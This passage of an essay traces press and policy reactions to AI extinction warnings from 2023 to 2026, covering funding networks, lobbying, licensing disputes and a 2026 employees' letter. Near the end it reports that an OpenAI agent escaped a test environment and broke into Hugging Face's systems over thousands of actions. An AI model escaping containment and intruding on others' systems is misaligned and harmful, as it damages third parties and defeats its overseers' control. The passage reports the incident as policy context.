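The Trade and Technology Council meeting in Luleå began on the day CAIS published its statement. Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) set the code against a background of warnings about AI and "the risks it poses to humanity". A few days later, Scott discussed the code's origins on a podcast, not in POLITICO. In Hendrix (2023), *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting*, he said that the council's talks on AI had been technical and obscure until ChatGPT arrived, and that two or three months before Luleå, officials decided to do something about generative AI, "or to be seen to be doing something". The Commission wrote the note itself, and Vestager handed it over at a lunch.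 On his account, the extinction statement may have added to the pressure, but it did not start the work.

Scott also thought the White House was taking "a very industry-led approach" to AI, and he expected Europe and America to struggle to agree on a code that went beyond platitudes.

London was at least as cautious as Washington. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). All three signed the extinction statement within the week. Even so, the day after the statement appeared, Hayward (2023) wrote in the New Statesman article *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* that the British government was still "keenly light touch". West Wing Playbook's preview of Sunak's June visit to Washington mentioned Ukraine and relations between the two countries, but not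 AI.

### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of the extinction statement repeated a complaint they had made about the pause letter. Meyer quoted Emily Bender, who wanted people to worry about the "real harms" that corporations were doing in the name of AI. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once. Neither West Wing Playbook on 30 May nor Digital Future Daily on 31 May quoted Hendrycks.

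Schreckinger (2023) had already described this quarrel in *Inside the AI culture war*, POLITICO's Digital Future Daily of 15 May. He reported that researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and researchers who study existential risk were sniping at each other on Twitter and in the press. He thought both camps had persuasive points and that their feud was "sabotaging an effective AI response". He also made the common mistake of describing the pause letter as a call to pause "AI research".

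Three researchers told Schreckinger that the camps should cooperate. Carina Prunkl, an AI ethicist at Oxford, saw "a lot of common ground". According to the newsletter, work on bias would probably also yield tools to deal with later dangers. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, saw no inherent trade-off between approaching AI cautiously and making it just. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute suggested that both camps unite against a common enemy and scrutinise companies such as Microsoft and Google. Uniting against these companies became harder two weeks later, when executives from both signed the extinction statement.

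The extinction warning did not crowd present harms out of these newsletters. Deepfakes took up most of West Wing Playbook's item on AI, and Robertson used the extinction statement mainly to introduce his hall of shame. But these few newsletters are only a small part of what POLITICO published, and its front-page stories may well have given extinction more attention than present harms.

Politicians did not talk mostly about extinction in June either. Fortune (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, listed lost jobs, misinformation and new weapons before "the risk of being unable to manage this new technology altogether" when he set out his plans for AI law. In the same month, the European Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act. CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, cited POLITICO's report that the likely sticking point in the coming negotiations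 was a present-day concern, whether to make exceptions for law enforcement. "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios," said Brando Benifei, one of the two members steering the bill, in Vanham and Gordon (2023), *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*, a Fortune newsletter.

Congress is a less useful test of whether talk of extinction crowds out other AI issues. In a single week of May, it held hearings on Altman's warnings, the government's own use of AI, and the ownership of AI-made images and songs, which supports Hendrycks as far as attention goes. But if POLITICO's reporters were right that no AI law was coming before the election, talk of extinction could not have displaced one.

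AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* makes a more serious accusation, that AI companies saw how powerful the story was and pushed it. It also argues that politicians and journalists probably found the story more relatable than statistical bias, and that it helped companies escape strict rules. Altman's behaviour that May gives this argument some support. According to CSET, he said OpenAI might leave the EU if it found the AI Act too burdensome, and later walked that back. A company can easily support action against extinction while it fights a rule that would apply to its products in a few years. Still, Altman's motives are little evidence of whether the danger is real, and many signatories had no company to protect.

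Hendrycks's reply is weakest on money. Senators can hold hearings on both bias and extinction in the same week, but donors can't spend the same money on research into both. One researcher, whom Schreckinger quoted anonymously, said that people who work on social justice often envy the "lavish funding and media coverage" that the existential-risk camp receives, much of it thanks to billionaire patrons.

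## Late 2023 to 2026: from the warnings to the people behind them

By the autumn of 2023, POLITICO was also covering the money behind the warnings. On 14 September, it published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, followed in October by Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Both headlines are about who influences a government rather than whether the warnings are true, though "doomers" is not a neutral word.

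### Open Philanthropy's fellows

Bordelon investigated Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the work on existential risk. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money. Bordelon reported that it was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

Lazzaro (2023) summarised his evidence for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, who was leading the Senate's inquiry into AI rules, had three main allies on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled a plan for AI licences, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security,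 and for two congressional committees involved in AI rules. Rounds had opposed the pause letter that spring, so the fellows did not work only for people who already agreed with it.

Lazzaro doesn't mention the pause letter or the extinction statement in her summary, but she quotes Bordelon's description of a network "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks", which is roughly what both statements had tried to do in public.

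Open Philanthropy had itself published much of this information. In 2021 it advertised for applicants and listed "drafting legislation" among the things a congressional fellow might do. In its record of a January 2022 grant, it put the cost of that year's group at $2,869,940 and listed the fellows with their host organisations. Lazzaro's claim that it was "covertly wielding influence" is therefore too strong, because a reporter could find out who funded the fellows. It is fair to complain, though, that a voter who called a senator's office would probably not have known who paid the person advising on AI.

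The arrangement was also legal. Lazzaro traced it to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in government. It had a precedent in the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, on which Open Philanthropy partly modelled its programme. In 2019, 100 offices were interested in the association's 30 congressional fellows. Congress is short of people who understand technology and welcomes fellows it does not have to pay.

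By the time Bordelon wrote, a young nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service was running the fellowship. Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told POLITICO that Horizon and Open Philanthropy were separate. He said Horizon's founders had begun "as consultants to Open Phil" until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He also denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. His reply appears in The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile right-wing retelling of Bordelon's article.

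Levine's denial can't be right for the 2022 group. Open Philanthropy invited those applications, planned the training, paid some fellows directly and had to agree to any renewal. He was presumably talking about later groups, for which Horizon did this work. The money still came largely from the same people. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

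These facts establish who paid whom, and many of Bordelon's sources also called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described it in the Examiner as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description is imprecise because Open Philanthropy is a funder and sells no AI, but it does have ties to AI companies. It was an early backer of OpenAI, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky once sat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz has invested.

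Horizon told the Examiner that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions" and that host offices decide what fellows work on. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon told the paper that the fellows disagree among themselves, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

The Examiner's best example of possible influence is Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. He hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would put American buyers of the most advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. This suggests influence but does not prove it. The bill would probably reduce the chipmaker Nvidia's foreign sales while helping American AI companies get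 chips, so even if a fellow had written the whole bill, it would be hard to say which part of "the industry" had won.

### Would licences help the big companies?

Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold AI systems to account, told Bordelon she thought Open Philanthropy's network favoured licences for advanced AI, and that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she said, in a quotation that The New American reprinted.

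Levine answered that the rules would do the opposite. He said regulations aimed at the most powerful models would fall on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would leave alone the start-ups and independent researchers who build less dangerous systems. Bordelon wrote that many AI experts disputed this, and cited Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Venkatasubramanian said that limits on who may work on risky AI would give today's leaders an advantage. He summed up the message of groups aligned with Open Philanthropy as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you."

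Raji and Levine were partly talking about different companies. As Levine said, a licence that applies only to the largest models would not affect a start-up building a modest product on a small one. Raji's argument is stronger for a start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI at the frontier, which would face legal fees, audits and delays before it had any revenue. The effect would depend on where Congress set the threshold and whether it changed it as computing got cheaper. Neither argument is evidence about motive, because someone who sincerely fears extinction and someone who wants to protect OpenAI's market share could support the same licence.

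### Objections to the investigation

Some of the published objections came from effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and has close ties to Open Philanthropy. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, a forum discussion, one participant accused POLITICO of a history of bad faith and of holding criticism to a much lower standard than the defence. The main example was a quote from Venkatasubramanian about people who say AI is "going to take over the world, Terminator, blah blah blah". He then asked what the basis for such claims was, and another participant pointed out that people in the movement had written about that at length, where any reporter could find it.

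The complaint has some merit, because a reader of the passages quoted in the discussion would learn that some people fear AI and who pays them, but not much about why they are afraid. Other participants were less indignant. One replied that the community had written its arguments in jargon for insiders and was itself to blame if outsiders missed them. Another thought the point about investments, board seats and marriage was "a very reasonable thing to say".

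The same person guessed, with 70 percent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with other foundations and companies that court Congress. That may well be true, but POLITICO had also scrutinized funding from outside effective altruism. In December 2022, it published Alex Thompson's *Ex-Google boss helps fund dozens of jobs in Biden's administration*, which raised much the same question about another billionaire, Eric Schmidt.

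### From fellowships to lobbying

In February 2024, Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that two nonprofits had started to lobby Congress directly. One was CAIS, which had published the extinction statement, and the other was the Center for AI Policy, a separate group with a similar name. Each had spent close to $100,000 in a single quarter. The public record is not much more exact, because lobbyists need only report their fees to the nearest $10,000, as ProPublica explains.

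CAIS lobbies through a sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which it set up in July 2023. The fund had two employees that year, took in $718,870 and spent $139,139, according to Cause IQ. If the fund paid that quarter's lobbying bill itself, the bill made up around 70 percent of its spending for the year. The Center for AI Policy worked by meeting most of the congressional staff responsible for AI for half an hour about once a quarter.

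These are small sums for Washington. By Lazzaro's figures, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, or about $17 million a quarter. The quarterly figure covers all their lobbying, including on taxes and antitrust, but it is still more than eighty times what the two nonprofits spent together. The word "billionaires" in the headline accurately describes the source of the money but gives a poor idea of the amount.

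Critics drew the same conclusion as they had about the fellows, that talk of catastrophe helps the large AI companies by distracting Congress and keeping out competitors. The claim about distraction fits the Center for AI Policy poorly. The center wanted developers of high-risk systems to need permits and to be liable for severe harm, and a company hoping to avoid regulation would not normally pay someone to ask for those rules. Raji's objection to licences does apply to the permits.

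The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CAIS's lobbying arm, has since changed how it describes itself. Cause IQ describes its purpose as reducing "societal-scale risks", a phrase from the extinction statement. The fund now says it wants to "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and guard against threats to national security, which presumably appeals more to a Congress worried about China.

### Ted Lieu asks for a specific threat

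In May 2024, POLITICO's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described how technology companies and investors were persuading Washington that fears of an AI catastrophe were overblown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who studied computer science and signed the CAIS statement, had been "freaked out" by AI at the start of 2023. He now told Bordelon that he wanted someone to identify a specific threat before he would legislate against it.

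Lieu's request was reasonable, and he had not said that the risk was imaginary. It was a natural response to the extinction statement, which was vague enough for everyone to sign but gave a legislator who took it seriously nothing to put in a bill. Lieu could believe every word of it and still not know whether to regulate biology labs, chip sales or chatbots.

Two years later, some Democrats were worried about money from AI companies' allies. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told POLITICO that his party was "in the wilderness" on AI policy and could not "let the AI money silence us". He was apparently referring to super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit on elections. *AI's Economic Reckoning*, a newsletter item from Rep. Ted Lieu's office on his website, quotes Casar and also reports that many senior Democrats privately saw no advantage in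 proposing a law on the most advanced AI until the next Congress.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

FLI had meanwhile raised its demands. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks) until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Bengio, Hinton and Wozniak signed, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

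The next major appeal, Pacing the Frontier (2026), asked for much less. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published it on 28 July 2026. POLITICO's headline, as listed in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), was "AI staffers urge US to help 'deliberately pace' tech development". POLITICO carefully took its key phrase from the letter, made clear that employees signed rather than companies, and avoided the word "pause", which would have been wrong.

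The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for slowing down, in case the world needs them. Unlike FLI in 2023, they did not ask anyone to stop. They particularly feared that AI would soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They gave no date and no threshold that would trigger a slowdown. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted that they also left the pacing mechanisms undefined, much as FLI had left its threshold open in 2023.

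The signatories had changed more than the request. No leading lab had backed FLI's pause, and no leader from Meta had signed the extinction statement. In 2026, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the employees' letter, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it as companies. Nonprofits helped, as they had in 2023, and Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) named Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI as supporters.

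The employees also wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. FLI had guessed this in 2023, and it now had better evidence, because more than a thousand people at those labs were saying so.

An accident that month had probably helped prompt the letter. One of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. The AI Daily Brief called this almost certainly the main catalyst for the letter. Although a computer break-in is far less serious than extinction, it was closer to the specific threat Lieu had asked for than anything in the extinction statement.

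Critics reused some arguments from 2023. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst and long-standing opponent of technology regulation, said a global pacing body would not constrain China, and others suspected established companies of trying to keep out new competitors. The most common reply was a new one, that if the employees thought their work was moving too fast, they could slow down. Critics could not have said this to FLI, which had no frontier models to stop training. The employees answered that a rival would overtake them, which is logically sound but unlikely to reassure anyone outside the industry. The AI Daily Brief's survey of the reactions includes no complaints about hype, which were prominent in 2023.

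Officials were, if anything, more divided than before. In 2023 the Biden White House had politely pointed to work it was already doing. In September 2026, after Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down, White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported mixed reactions from policymakers around the world. Hallas's *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (2026) reported that President Trump had largely dismissed such concerns as fearmongering.

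Some members of Congress, including Bernie Sanders, went further than the employees had. In December, Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, called for an immediate pause on both advanced AI development and data centre construction (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, TIME). FLI had not asked for a pause on data centre construction in its pause letter.
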